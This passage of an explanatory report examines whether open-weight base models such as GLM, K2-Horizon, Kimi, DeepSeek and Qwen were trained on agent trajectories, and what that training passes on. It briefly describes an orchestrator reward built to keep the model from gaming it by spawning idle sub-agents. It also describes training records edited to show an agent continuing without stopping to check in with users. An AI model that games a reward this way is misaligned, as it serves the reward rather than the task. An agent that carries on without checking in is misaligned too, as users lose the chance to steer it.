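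Meituan then compared a model from the old recipe with one from the agent-enhanced recipe on τ²-Bench, which tests agents in conversations with simulated customers. The enhanced model scored higher on pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. This is evidence that agent data in mid-training teaches a model a usable skill, though it comes from one benchmark and from the company that built the data.

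The university's models are the best documented of the group. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Their developers, the K2 Team, introduced agent data "as soon as context extension begins rather than reserving it for post-training". The largest model was trained on agent data from the first of its four mid-training stages, which together used about 1.9 trillion tokens.

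One of the team's sources is O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks people do in different occupations. The team matched each task to online tool servers that might help with it. A language model then wrote a workplace request that needs several tools from more than one server, and an answer key listing the required tool calls. An event planner's request might give the date of an outdoor dinner and the number of guests, and leave the agent to check the forecast, find an indoor venue and draft a message to the caterer. The request never names the tools. Some versions leave out one to three details, so the agent has to ask for them.

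The K2 Team's mid-training data included trajectories of an agent using only simulated tools. Live servers were too unstable for large numbers of runs, so the team had another language model read each tool's documentation and make up realistic outputs. The trajectories teach a model to plan across several services and to ask when something is missing.

The K2 Team also reports that early mid-training runs used poorly checked data and produced a model that "often hallucinated tool calls". The data included records in which the agent called tools that were never declared in the record. In response, the team added a validator that every conversational example must now pass.

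The Qwen team is less clear about whether its base models contain agent data. Its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training that starts from the general-purpose Qwen3-Next base model and adapts it towards code reasoning, whole repositories and "agent-style interaction patterns". Most of the data is natural. The team wanted to use only as much synthetic data as the model needed to handle common tasks reliably, because too much synthetic data can make responses less varied and later fine-tuning less effective.

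"Agent-style interaction patterns" describes an aim that a developer could pursue partly with natural software data, such as pull requests with their discussion. Singhal and colleagues, who modelled their own recipe partly on Qwen's, describe Qwen's more specifically as combining pull-request data with agent traces, but add that Qwen doesn't explain exactly how. This model's mid-training therefore seems to include agent traces, but nobody outside Alibaba can say in what form.

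### How much agent text is that?

Zhipu calls the agent data in GLM-4.5 "large-scale", and Meituan calls its own "moderate-scale". Neither gives a token count, so Meituan could have used more agent data than Zhipu.

If the trajectories appeared only in GLM-5's last two stages, which total 550 billion tokens, the model would have seen 5.5 billion tokens of them at 1 per cent of the mix, or 55 billion at 10 per cent, the share in NVIDIA's blend. Zhipu's description is consistent with either figure. Zhipu reports around 10 million pairs of issues and pull requests and 160 billion unique tokens for its natural software data, but it gives no count for the trajectories, the figure that matters most for agent training.

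The same is true of Qwen3-Coder-Next. Singhal and colleagues report that its mid-training used trillions of tokens, including 600 billion tokens of repository-level code in 370 programming languages, but they give no figure for the traces.

*K2-Horizon* gives figures for its agent data, but no overall total. The largest documented source is a set of 1.84 million research conversations, in which an agent searches the team's pre-training corpus, reads documents and writes up what it finds. The conversations contain 116.1 billion tokens, nearly three times the number of unique trace tokens in NVIDIA's blend. If the largest model was trained on each conversation once, they made up about 6 per cent of its mid-training.

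A smaller source, with 0.73 billion tokens, comes from a simulated research community in which ten researcher agents compete for credit, share code and trade favours while working on open problems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 plays all ten, so anyone who builds on a late K2-Horizon checkpoint inherits some training on Kimi K3's output.

The agent data comes to at least 116.8 billion tokens from these two sources, plus an unstated amount from the O\*NET trajectories. The team counts 13.8 million examples with tools across its mid-training sources. It also reports 1.17 trillion tokens of mid-training and post-training data combined, but that figure includes ordinary documents, so it isn't a total for agent data.

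The content of the conversations may matter more than their number. On its own, the model that generated them tended to answer after a handful of searches. The K2 Team wanted longer records, so it set targets of 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens and had a simulated user keep asking follow-up questions. When the model stalled, the program told it to continue, and the team later deleted those instructions from the record. The training text therefore shows an agent that keeps going for much longer than the original model would have. A downstream developer who wants a model that stops and checks in with the user might prefer a base model that wasn't trained on such records.

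Differences in learning rate also complicate comparisons. Zhipu gradually lowered the rate while training GLM-4.5, reaching a tenth of its peak by the end of mid-training, the stage in which it added the trajectories. For K2-Horizon, the K2 Team raised the rate back to its pre-training peak at the start of mid-training, when the training data already included agent data. The same number of trajectory tokens could therefore have changed K2-Horizon's weights more than GLM-4.5's, although no one has tested this.

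### Does the download include it?

The K2 Team released 380 separately tagged checkpoints across the six K2-Horizon models, covering every training stage. A downstream developer who wants to avoid the documented agent data can start from a checkpoint taken at the end of pre-training.

Even that checkpoint has had some training in multi-step work. Nearly 17 per cent of the pre-training corpus is worked problems with explicit reasoning, and other synthetic texts show planning or the weighing of alternatives. None of this is tool use, but a developer making a strict lineage claim would still want to search the corpus for agent records, and the pre-training data is available for that. For mid-training, the K2 Team released the data-generation pipelines instead of the data, so outsiders can produce similar trajectories but can't inspect the ones the model was trained on.

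The K2 Team also uses "base model" for the checkpoint at the end of mid-training. Before any supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, that checkpoint already completes 37.8 per cent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The finished model completes 70.2 per cent. The team warns that its mid-training checkpoints "have an advantage over base models" from other developers because the K2 checkpoints were trained on agent, instruction and chat data.

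The team also reports that neither mid-training nor reinforcement learning included trajectories from Terminus-2, the harness in these tests. The gap is visible in the results. At the end of mid-training, the agent got stuck in 12.9 per cent of attempts, repeatedly sending interrupts to a terminal when it could have waited. The team also examined 446 turns that followed unchanged output in the terminal data from the last mid-training stage, and the agent waited in none of them. But the team's statement covers only one harness, and the 37.8 per cent result shows how much terminal skill a model can have without Terminus-2 trajectories.

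*GLM-5* defines the base model as one that has gone through both pre-training and agentic mid-training, "similar to GLM-4.5", and later refers to "the base model at the end of mid-training". Zhipu then switched that model to an attention mechanism that needs less compute, using another 20 billion tokens and the same mid-training data. A GLM checkpoint with "base" in its name was therefore probably trained on agent trajectories. This is an inference from how Zhipu uses the word, since neither the GLM-4.5 nor the GLM-5 report links a particular download to a stage of training. A token count on the model card would settle it, because GLM-5 had been trained on 27 trillion tokens before mid-training and 28.5 trillion after.

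Whether the base model contains agent data may not come up for GLM-5, because Zhipu announces the release of the finished model and doesn't mention a separate base. Meituan's report also links to the finished LongCat reasoning model, which was trained with reinforcement learning in more than 10,000 environments. Anyone who builds on either model also inherits its agent post-training, so the exact amount of agent data in mid-training matters much less.

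The model card for Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base, which Alibaba offers as a separate download, could mislead readers into thinking the checkpoint predates mid-training, because it lists the training stage as "Pretraining". On the same card, Alibaba advertises "strong capabilities in tool calling, scaffold/template adaptation, and error detection/recovery" ("scaffold" is another word for a harness).

Qwen3-Coder-Next's training history also suggests that its base model contains agent data. Its specialised training began with mid-training on the Qwen3-Next base. A "Coder" base from before that point would just be the Qwen3-Next base under a new name, so Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base must have had at least part of the mid-training. The model card apparently uses "pretraining" to mean everything before SFT. It is less certain that the agent traces had been added by then, but the advertised skills make it likely.

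The same reasoning doesn't apply to Alibaba's general-purpose base models. In one of its benchmark tables, the K2 Team marks which models were trained on agentic and chat data, and leaves the space blank for the Qwen3.5 base models. This classification comes from the K2 Team rather than Alibaba, and a blank space is weak evidence that the data was absent.

In the table below, "inferred" means that the answer follows from a developer's terminology or naming and not from a direct statement.

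| Model | Agent data stated | Amount stated | Released checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | Synthetic trajectories in the last mid-training stage | "Large-scale", no token count | A "base" checkpoint comes after the agent data (inferred) |
| GLM-5 | Synthetic trajectories, with a larger share in later stages | No count; mid-training totals 1.55T tokens | Finished model, after agent post-training |
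| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Trajectories made from text and in executable environments | "Moderate-scale", no count; mid-training totals 540B tokens | Finished model, after agent post-training |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | "Agent-style interaction patterns"; agent traces, according to Singhal and colleagues | No count | Separate base, after at least part of mid-training (inferred) |
| K2-Horizon | Trajectories from the first mid-training stage onwards | At least 116.8B tokens, no total | Checkpoints from before, during and after |

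## What do the Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen reports say about their base models?

People who build on Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen often assume that the base models were trained on a lot of synthetic tool-use data, and the developers' reports support this for some of the models. DeepSeek added "agentic data" to V4 in mid-training, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on recordings of computer use well before post-training. For Kimi K2 and the general-purpose Qwen bases, the developers describe training on a lot of synthetic text, but they report that tool-use training came after the base checkpoint.

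This section labels agent data "documented" if the developer reports using it, "documented as absent" if the developer reports leaving it out, and "not documented" if the developer does neither. Developers seldom report what they leave out, so "documented as absent" is rare.

### Kimi K2

In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's Kimi Team describes a pre-training corpus of 15.5 trillion tokens in four domains: web text, code, mathematics and "knowledge". The team doesn't list tool use as a domain, and covers its tool-use data later in the report, under supervised fine-tuning.

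Some of K2's training corpus is synthetic. High-quality text is scarce, and a model that reads the same text too often starts to memorise it, so Moonshot had a language model rewrite factual documents in different styles and from different perspectives. It tested this on an early K2 checkpoint with SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8 per cent accuracy, ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4 per cent, and one pass over each of ten different rewrites gave 28.9 per cent. Moonshot rewrote each of the other large collections of factual text at most twice. It also rewrote mathematical documents in a style similar to a student's study notes and translated others into English.

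K2's base model trained on synthetic data, but a rewritten encyclopaedia article contains no tool calls, and a model learns nothing from it about reading a result and choosing the next step. This synthetic pre-training data is easy to confuse with the output of K2's huge synthetic tool-use pipeline.

The pipeline starts with descriptions of tools. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 descriptions of real tools from GitHub, written for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside software. It generated over 20,000 more by dividing broad fields, such as financial trading or robot control, into specific applications and writing tools for each. It then created thousands of agents, each made up of a set of standing instructions and a selection of tools. Each agent received tasks, and each task had a rubric that listed the success criteria, the expected tool use and some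 checkpoints.

In an invented example that matches Moonshot's description, one of these agents works for a library and has tools for finding loans, checking reservations and extending due dates. A member wants to keep a book for two more weeks. The rubric might require the agent to check whether anyone else has reserved the book before it extends the loan. One language model plays the member, with a personality and a way of talking. A simulator stands in for the library's computer system. It keeps track of changes, so if the agent extends the loan and looks it up again, the new date appears. It also varies the outcomes, so a call sometimes fails or only partly works. Afterwards, another language model compares the conversation with the rubric. If the agent never checked the reservations, Moonshot throws the record away.

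A simulator can make mistakes that a real system wouldn't, so for programming tasks the team also used real sandboxes, where the agent's code runs and the project's tests check whether it works. K2's reinforcement learning used similar environments built from GitHub pull requests and issues, with capacity for more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time.

Moonshot says this pipeline produced "tens of thousands" of training examples. If there were 50,000 of them and they averaged 20,000 tokens (both figures are guesses), the total would be one billion tokens. That would be a large fine-tuning set, but even if Moonshot had put all of it into the base model's pre-training data, it would have made up less than 0.01 per cent of the corpus.

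Kimi K2's launch announcement may have helped to spread the belief. It attributes the model's agentic abilities to "large-scale agentic data synthesis" and reinforcement learning, but describes the synthesis pipeline without naming the training stage that used its output. It also calls pre-training "the crucial foundation for Agentic Intelligence", so someone who read only the announcement could reasonably place the tool-use data in either pre-training or post-training. The technical report specifies the stage for the data it describes. Its introduction also calls agentic abilities "rare in natural data" and describes post-training as the stage that turns the base model's general knowledge into actions.

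Moonshot doesn't itemise the data it used near the end of K2's pre-training, though it gives the learning rate and sequence length. It trained K2 on 400 billion tokens in an annealing phase, a late stage in which the learning rate drops to a low level, and then on 60 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000 tokens to prepare the model for long documents. The four domains may not cover the data in these two stages. The schedule for the main run has 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and 5.5 trillion at a falling one, which already adds up to 15.5 trillion, so the last 460 billion appear to be extra.

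Zhipu, Meituan and *K2-Horizon* all added agent trajectories at these stages, as they lengthened their training sequences. Moonshot may have done the same without mentioning it, but K2's stages were poorly suited to long trajectories. Most of the tokens came in sequences of only 4,096 tokens, and even the longer sequences were shorter than the average trace in NVIDIA's corpus. The learning rate was also low, falling from a tenth of its peak to 3.5 per cent of it.

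Moonshot does not document whether K2's base model was trained on agent trajectories. It released the base weights alongside the finished model and recommended them to people "who want full control for fine-tuning and custom solutions". A developer who starts from the base weights avoids the tool-use pipeline described in the report, but can't rule out agent data in the last 460 billion tokens of pretraining.

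### Kimi K2.5 and K3

Moonshot built K2.5 from a K2 checkpoint saved near the end of pre-training. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot then trained this checkpoint on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, roughly doubling the training before SFT. K2's report therefore covers only about half of K2.5's pre-training.

The main text of the K2.5 report contains little evidence of agent data. A table of training stages lists "OS Screenshot" among the sources for joint pre-training on text and images. The mid-training that followed used 700 billion tokens, with sequence length increasing from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens. The table lists long text, long video and reasoning as its sources. Only the appendix names "agent data", as one of seven categories of visual training data. This category consists of screenshots and action trajectories from desktop, mobile and web environments,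 and includes "human-annotated demonstrations".

A trajectory of this kind might begin with a screenshot of a settings page and an instruction to change the time zone, followed by a click at a certain point on the screen, a screenshot of the menu that opens, another click, and so on. Moonshot calls this agent data, and its purpose is to teach a model to act on a computer. A developer could still argue that a record of a person's clicks is not an agent trajectory, because no AI agent took part. Moonshot documents that K2.5's pre-training included agent data but does not say how much.

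The text additions are harder to classify. Moonshot gave more weight to code and collected more whole repositories, issues, code reviews and commit histories, which developers produce in their ordinary work. Moonshot says its aims include better performance on "agentic coding subtasks such as patch generation and unit test writing", so it chose these records partly to prepare the model for agent work. A lineage claim that covers only trajectories would leave this data out, but broadening the claim to everything useful to an agent would exclude nearly every model trained on GitHub.

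The computer-use data alone doesn't seem to have made the base model a visual agent. Moonshot observes that pre-trained vision-language models "do not naturally perform vision-based tool-calling", so reinforcement learning has few successes to build on. Moonshot therefore fine-tuned K2.5 on text alone, with the model handling images through Python code. This was enough to start visual tool use, which Moonshot credits to the earlier joint training on text and images. Moonshot doesn't separate out how much the action trajectories contributed.

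For most downstream developers, the question about K2.5's base is academic, because Moonshot released only the post-trained checkpoint. Anyone who starts there also inherits an unusual kind of agent training. Moonshot taught K2.5 to act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and gives them to sub-agents that work at the same time. The reward for an answer $y$ to a task $x$ was

$$r(x,y) = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

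The last term measures how well the system did the task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because early in training it tended to do everything itself. With only this added reward, it could have scored well by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards it when sub-agents finish their parts. Moonshot reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the result counted. A company that fine-tunes K2.5 to summarise contracts starts from weights trained this way, even if its product never delegates anything.

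Less is clear about K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that followed in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) places reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks under post-training. For the earlier stages, it mentions only "refined training and data recipes". K3 also has a new architecture, so it would have needed a separate training run, which may not have included K2.5's computer-use data. Moonshot seems likely to have reused that data, however, because K3 has built-in vision.

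Before launching K3, Kimi promised the "full model weights", which meant the weights would be complete but did not specify a training stage. The model card describes the download as a "native multimodal agentic model", which fits the post-trained model much better than a checkpoint saved before SFT. When a company such as Harvey refers to "a Kimi K3 base", it therefore probably means the finished K3, including its agentic reinforcement learning.

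### DeepSeek from V3 to V4.1

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is now mostly of historical interest, but its documentation comes closest to showing that a base model had no agent training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a reasoning model trained from the V3 base. The paper's supplementary material says the base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added on purpose. Agent trajectories used for training are almost always synthetic, so this rules out a deliberate tool-use corpus for V3, but not agent logs that happened to be on those web pages.

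DeepSeek gives no such assurance for its later models. For V3.1, released in August 2025, it trained the V3 base on 839 billion more tokens in long sequences. The model card attributes the growth of this stage to additional long documents but doesn't describe them, so they could include agent trajectories. For V3.2, DeepSeek then trained on more than 940 billion further tokens from the same mix of long-context data to adapt the model to a more efficient attention mechanism. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also describes a large synthetic agent programme, with over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but places it in post-training. DeepSeek doesn't document whether the base of either model was trained on agent data.

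In the data construction section of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it strengthened the models' coding by "incorporating agentic data during the mid-training phase". The section gives no other details about this data, such as a definition of "agentic data", the model that produced it, or a token count. The data could consist of full trajectories from coding agents, single tool calls, or pull requests rearranged to look like an agent's work. At least some of it was very likely written to teach tool use, since DeepSeek calls it "agentic" and lists ordinary programming text separately.

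The same section describes how DeepSeek filtered its web data to remove "batched auto-generated and templated content", because models that train on too much machine-made text can lose quality and variety. This filter applies only to text from the web, not to data that DeepSeek chose to add.

V4's base models were almost certainly trained on the agentic data. DeepSeek counts everything in the section towards a "pre-training corpus" of more than 32 trillion tokens, and later applies SFT to "the base model". The base model is therefore the model after training on the whole corpus, including mid-training. However, DeepSeek doesn't say where mid-training begins. It describes the run by sequence length, which grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and one million, and by learning rate, which dropped to a tenth of its peak near the end.

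The missing count of agent tokens matters more because the corpus is so large. NVIDIA's 50.3 billion trace tokens would be only about 0.16 per cent of DeepSeek's 32 trillion. DeepSeek could have used several times as much agent text as NVIDIA and still accurately described its corpus as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents.

DeepSeek tested its base models on knowledge, language, reasoning, code, mathematics and long documents, but not on agent tasks. On HumanEval, which tests short Python functions, the larger V4 base model scored 76.8 per cent, against 62.8 per cent for V3.2's base. On the other code benchmark, BigCodeBench, which has more practical programs, the V4 model scored lower, at 59.2 per cent against 63.9. DeepSeek also changed the architecture, the size and much of the data between the two models, so neither result isolates the effect of the agentic data.

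Its successor, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), trained on a different kind of agent data. DeepSeek collected "computer-use trajectories" to improve the model's understanding of agent tasks that involve images, much as Moonshot had done for K2.5. These trajectories are in the multimodal part of a 45-trillion-token pre-training corpus. DeepSeek reports a seven-to-one ratio of text-only to multimodal tokens, so the multimodal part has about 5.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of that part is trajectories, but 1 per cent would be 56 billion tokens, slightly more than NVIDIA's trace data.

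V4.1-Flash is also an exception to NVIDIA's point that long trajectories don't fit into early pre-training. DeepSeek trained it from the start on multimodal data and on sequences of 64,000 tokens, which are long enough to hold an average trajectory in NVIDIA's corpus. DeepSeek doesn't say when in training it used the computer-use trajectories, so a downstream developer can't assume that an early checkpoint, if one became available, would be free of them.

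For the text in V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek removed model-generated material that added little information, such as the output of "less capable models" and poor machine translations. It left open the use of better synthetic text, and describes experiments with models that help improve the data as a basis for future large-scale synthesis. Because the filter is for quality, a good record of a strong agent fixing a difficult bug could pass it.

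### Qwen's general-purpose bases

Product developers build on Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen bases, and researchers use them as a starting point for measuring what agentic mid-training adds, as the AgentFounder and MidTool teams did.

Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, from December 2024, gives no indication that the pre-training data included agent trajectories. It describes 18 trillion tokens of pre-training data, some of it written by earlier Qwen models. The general models also trained on data made for two specialised lines, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. The mathematical data included synthetic questions with worked answers, which are closer to chat than to ordinary web text but involve no tools.

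The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, double the size of the previous one, used in three stages. The first has over 30 trillion tokens of general text, the second about 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, and the third hundreds of billions in sequences of 32,768 tokens. Alibaba used its older models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. The report describes training on tool calls only in post-training, where reinforcement learning taught the model to call tools through set interfaces. Qwen3's bases have therefore seen large amounts of synthetic instruction data, but the report does not document agent trajectories in their training. The specialised Qwen3-Coder-Next base did have mid-training aimed at agents. The K2 Team's table has a blank space for the newer Qwen3.5 bases, which does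 not establish how Alibaba trained them.

Alibaba released base weights for the Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and for the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that the AgentFounder team used. It never released them for the 32-billion-parameter model or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. Developers who want to build on either of these have to start from the finished version, which went through full post-training, including reinforcement learning on tool calls. A developer who picks the 32B over the 14B for better quality may not notice that the 32B has already had this agent training.

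There is direct evidence that Qwen2.5's base models behave like more than plain text predictors. If a model trained only on ordinary documents is given an exam question without a chat template, it may well continue with another question, since that is what usually follows in a document. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models, with and without templates, and had another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question, while DeepSeek-V3's base model had the lowest answering rate of the group.

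Liu and colleagues suggest that Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on questions and answers joined together as continuous text, which fits Alibaba's description of its mathematical data. The difference between Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 also points to data Alibaba added, rather than to chatbot conversations on the web, from which any recent model would learn to answer. DeepSeek-V3 came out only a few months after Qwen2.5 and must have trained on much the same web, although the two companies filter their web text differently.

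People often argue that Qwen's base models are "already post-trained" because they answer maths questions without a template. This result shows that a base checkpoint can have a habit people associate with chat assistants. It isn't evidence of tool use, because answering a maths question takes a single response and no tool calls. A developer who sees this behaviour in a base model has learned something about the instruction data, but would need separate evidence about agent data.

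### Why silence doesn't show absence

| Model | What the developer reports about data before post-training | Status of agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Four domains of text, with the last 460B tokens not itemised | Not documented |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer-use trajectories in joint pre-training | Documented, no amount |
| Kimi K3 | "Refined training and data recipes" | Not documented in the abstract |
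| DeepSeek-V3 | Web pages and e-books, with no deliberate synthetic data | Deliberate use documented as absent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V3.2 | Further long documents | Not documented |
| DeepSeek-V4 | "Agentic data" in mid-training | Documented, no amount or description |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Computer-use trajectories in multimodal pre-training | Documented, no amount |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 general bases | Synthetic questions, answers and instructions | Not documented |

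A base model may have been trained on agent trajectories even if its report doesn't document any. One reason the report might not mention them is that developers sort their data by subject, while "agent trajectory" describes a form. A record of an agent repairing a Python library is code, and a record of one researching the history of the Louvre could count as knowledge. Moonshot's four domains for K2 could accurately describe a corpus with no trajectories or one with billions of tokens of them.

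Reports also refer back to older reports. Moonshot refers readers to the Kimi K1.5 report for most of K2's data processing, and to the K2 report for most of K2.5's text data. DeepSeek describes V4's corpus as an extension of V3's. As a result, no single document lists every data source, and a source that a developer added between two reports may appear in neither.

How much silence should count depends on how likely the developer would have been to mention agent data. Let $p$ be the probability, before reading the report, that the developer used it, and $q$ the probability that a developer who used it would mention it. Then

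$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is one half. If developers mention agent data 90 per cent of the time when they have used it ($q = 0.9$), the probability that they used it falls to 9 per cent when a report doesn't mention it. If they mention it only half the time, the probability falls to 33 per cent.

A fairly high $q$ is reasonable for K2 because Moonshot was promoting the model for its agentic abilities and devoted several pages to its tool-use pipeline, so agent data in pre-training would have been worth mentioning. But Moonshot disclosed its use of such data for K2.5 in an appendix, and DeepSeek gave V4's agentic data one clause. Disclosures this short could easily have been cut in editing. The lack of any mention in the K2 report is some evidence that the base has no agent trajectories, but it is too weak to support a lineage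 claim.

Even a complete list of the sources a developer chose would leave out agent transcripts it collected by accident. People post these transcripts in code repositories, bug reports, blog posts and public datasets, and web crawlers collect them along with everything else. DeepSeek noticed this with chatbot answers. In the same supplementary material where it says it did not deliberately add synthetic text to V3's data, it reports that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the V3 base model may have learned from them indirectly.

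Agent logs can enter a corpus the same way, and even a tiny share would matter for a strict lineage claim. If one token in 100,000 of K2's main corpus came from such logs, the model would have trained on 155 million tokens of them, more than all of SWE-smith, the public set of coding-agent trajectories. No report would list a source that small. The logs would probably have less effect than a fine-tuning set of the same size, because they would be scattered among trillions of other tokens and the model would have to predict the tools' output as well as the agent's actions.

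Filters remove some of this material, such as long runs of near-identical tool calls, which resemble the templated pages that DeepSeek discards. But these filters target repetitive or low-quality text rather than agent text in general, so the best logs are the most likely to get through. The supply is also growing as more people use coding agents and publish the results. V3's crawl dates from 2024, when few people did this. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek sought out recent repositories and commits, which agents are more likely to have helped write.

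## How much agentic skill does the base pass on?

After identical post-training, a base model with agentic mid-training usually scores higher than the same base without it. The gap is often three to ten points on standard benchmarks. It has reached 19 points in one harness, and it can shrink to almost nothing when the downstream developer has very good agent data of their own.

### One recipe, two bases

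To measure this, researchers start from one checkpoint, mid-train a copy of it on agent data, and post-train both versions on the same examples with the same settings. They then run both on the same benchmark in the same harness. If $S(b, p)$ is the score of base $b$ after post-training $p$, the inherited lead is

$$\Delta(p) = S(b_{\text{mid-trained}},\, p) - S(b_{\text{plain}},\, p)$$

The post-training is the same in both terms, so it alone can't explain the difference. Comparing finished models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 would reveal much less, because they also differ in architecture and post-training data. The controlled comparison matches the choice of a downstream developer who can start from a checkpoint saved before or after agentic mid-training.

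Researchers post-train both bases before testing because agent benchmarks are unreliable on raw base models, which often misuse tools or get stuck in loops.

The mid-trained base has had more training of every kind, so its lead could come from extra code, longer sequences or more tokens rather than the agent data. Ruling this out requires a third model with the same amount of mid-training but no agent data, which only some of the experiments include.

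### Three fine-tuning sets for web research

Su and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with AgentFounder's base, which is the same model after their agentic mid-training. They fine-tuned both on three datasets, A, B and C. Each combines general conversation with agent trajectories, but the datasets differ in how they order the two and in how the trajectories present the agent's reasoning.

The table gives the plain base's score first, then the mid-trained base's. The BrowseComp benchmarks consist of hard web searches in English and Chinese, GAIA tests a general assistant, and Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects.

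| Benchmark | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, English | 26.9 → 31.4 | 28.6 → 39.9 | 24.5 → 38.8 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 29.8 → 35.6 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 36.7 → 44.3 |
| GAIA | 67.0 → 72.8 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 68.9 → 71.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 23.5 → 30.4 | 27.0 → 31.5 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

All twelve scores rose, by an average of about six points with each dataset, but the individual gains varied widely. With set B, the English BrowseComp score rose by 11.3 points and the GAIA score by only one, which is a single extra correct answer on the 103-question version the team used.

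Su and colleagues conclude that agentic mid-training helps more with finding information than with questions that also need a lot of knowledge and reasoning. The results with sets B and C fit this conclusion, but the largest gain with set A was on Humanity's Last Exam.

Fine-tuning data can matter as much as the base, so a developer with better agent data can overtake one who starts from a better base. On the Chinese BrowseComp, the plain base fine-tuned on set C scored 36.7, slightly above the mid-trained base fine-tuned on set A.

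Much of the benefit of mid-training comes early. When the team varied the amount, the average score over several benchmarks, with three attempts per task, rose from 54.2 to 62.2 by 315 billion tokens. The first 15 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of the data, gave 3.8 of those eight points. Developers who build on a base model therefore can't assume that agent data had a small effect just because the base model's developer describes the amount as small.

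Mid-training can also help when the data contains no complete agent runs. In a separate test with set A, the team mid-trained on 50 billion tokens of its first-step data, in which the agent's tool calls never run. This raised the English BrowseComp score from 26.9 to 31.4 and the GAIA score from 67.0 to 72.8. The full AgentFounder base got the same scores with the same fine-tuning.

The head start is also visible during fine-tuning. After the same 1,340 steps on set A, the plain base had a loss of 0.87 and the most heavily mid-trained base had a loss of 0.80. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 42 and 45 per cent for the correct token. The difference per token is modest, but an agent run can contain tens of thousands of tokens.

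AgentFounder has no control model mid-trained on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text, so the experiment shows that the mid-trained base passes something on, but not how much of it comes from the agent data.

### Agent traces or just more code?

NVIDIA's experiment most cleanly separates agent traces from natural software data. Singhal and colleagues mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on their full blend for 100 billion tokens, then repeated the run without the agent traces. They gave both versions and the original base the same 100 billion tokens of SFT.

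| Benchmark and harness | No mid-training | Mid-trained without traces | Mid-trained with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, OpenHands | 55.9 | 57.1 | 59.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus-2 | 22.9 | 18.5 | 25.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 |
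| SWE-bench Verified, Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 |

On SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, mid-training without traces added 0.8 points, and the traces added another 3.0. The traces make up only a tenth of the blend but account for about four fifths of the gain on this benchmark and about two thirds on the multilingual one. On Terminal-Bench, the model mid-trained without traces did worse than the original base, though some of the drop may be chance because the benchmark has only 89 tasks.

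Averaged over all six harnesses, the SWE-bench Verified score was 48.1 for the plain base, 49.9 without traces and 59.8 with them. The gain was smallest in OpenHands, which NVIDIA used for its main results, and largest in Codex, at 19 points. The plain model already did fairly well in OpenHands, so it had less room to improve there.

Familiarity with the harness probably explains part of this, because Codex has the largest share of trajectories in an early snapshot of NVIDIA's trace corpus. But the score also rose by 14 points in Pi, which doesn't appear by name in that snapshot, although some traces have generic or unknown labels. Singhal and colleagues never trained on traces from a single harness, so they can't say how much of the improvement comes from the variety of harnesses and how much comes from training on traces at all.

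NVIDIA's larger, 120-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training and a short SFT, its SWE-bench Verified score in OpenHands rose only from 71.3 to 71.9, but its average in five other harnesses rose from 54.8 to 63.3. Someone who tested this model only in OpenHands would conclude that it had inherited almost nothing. A downstream developer's customers may well run the model in a harness that the developer never tried.

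More mid-training helped the smaller model on some benchmarks. After 500 billion tokens and the same full SFT, SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.7 to 64.5, the multilingual benchmark from 55.8 to 62.8, the harder SWE-bench Pro from 32.0 to 35.5, and Terminal-Bench from 22.6 to 23.6. SWE-bench Verified reached 64.1 after only 100 billion tokens, while the multilingual score kept climbing. The mid-trained model also failed less often by filling its context window, 13 times in 2,193 attempts at SWE-bench Pro compared with 91 for the plain model.

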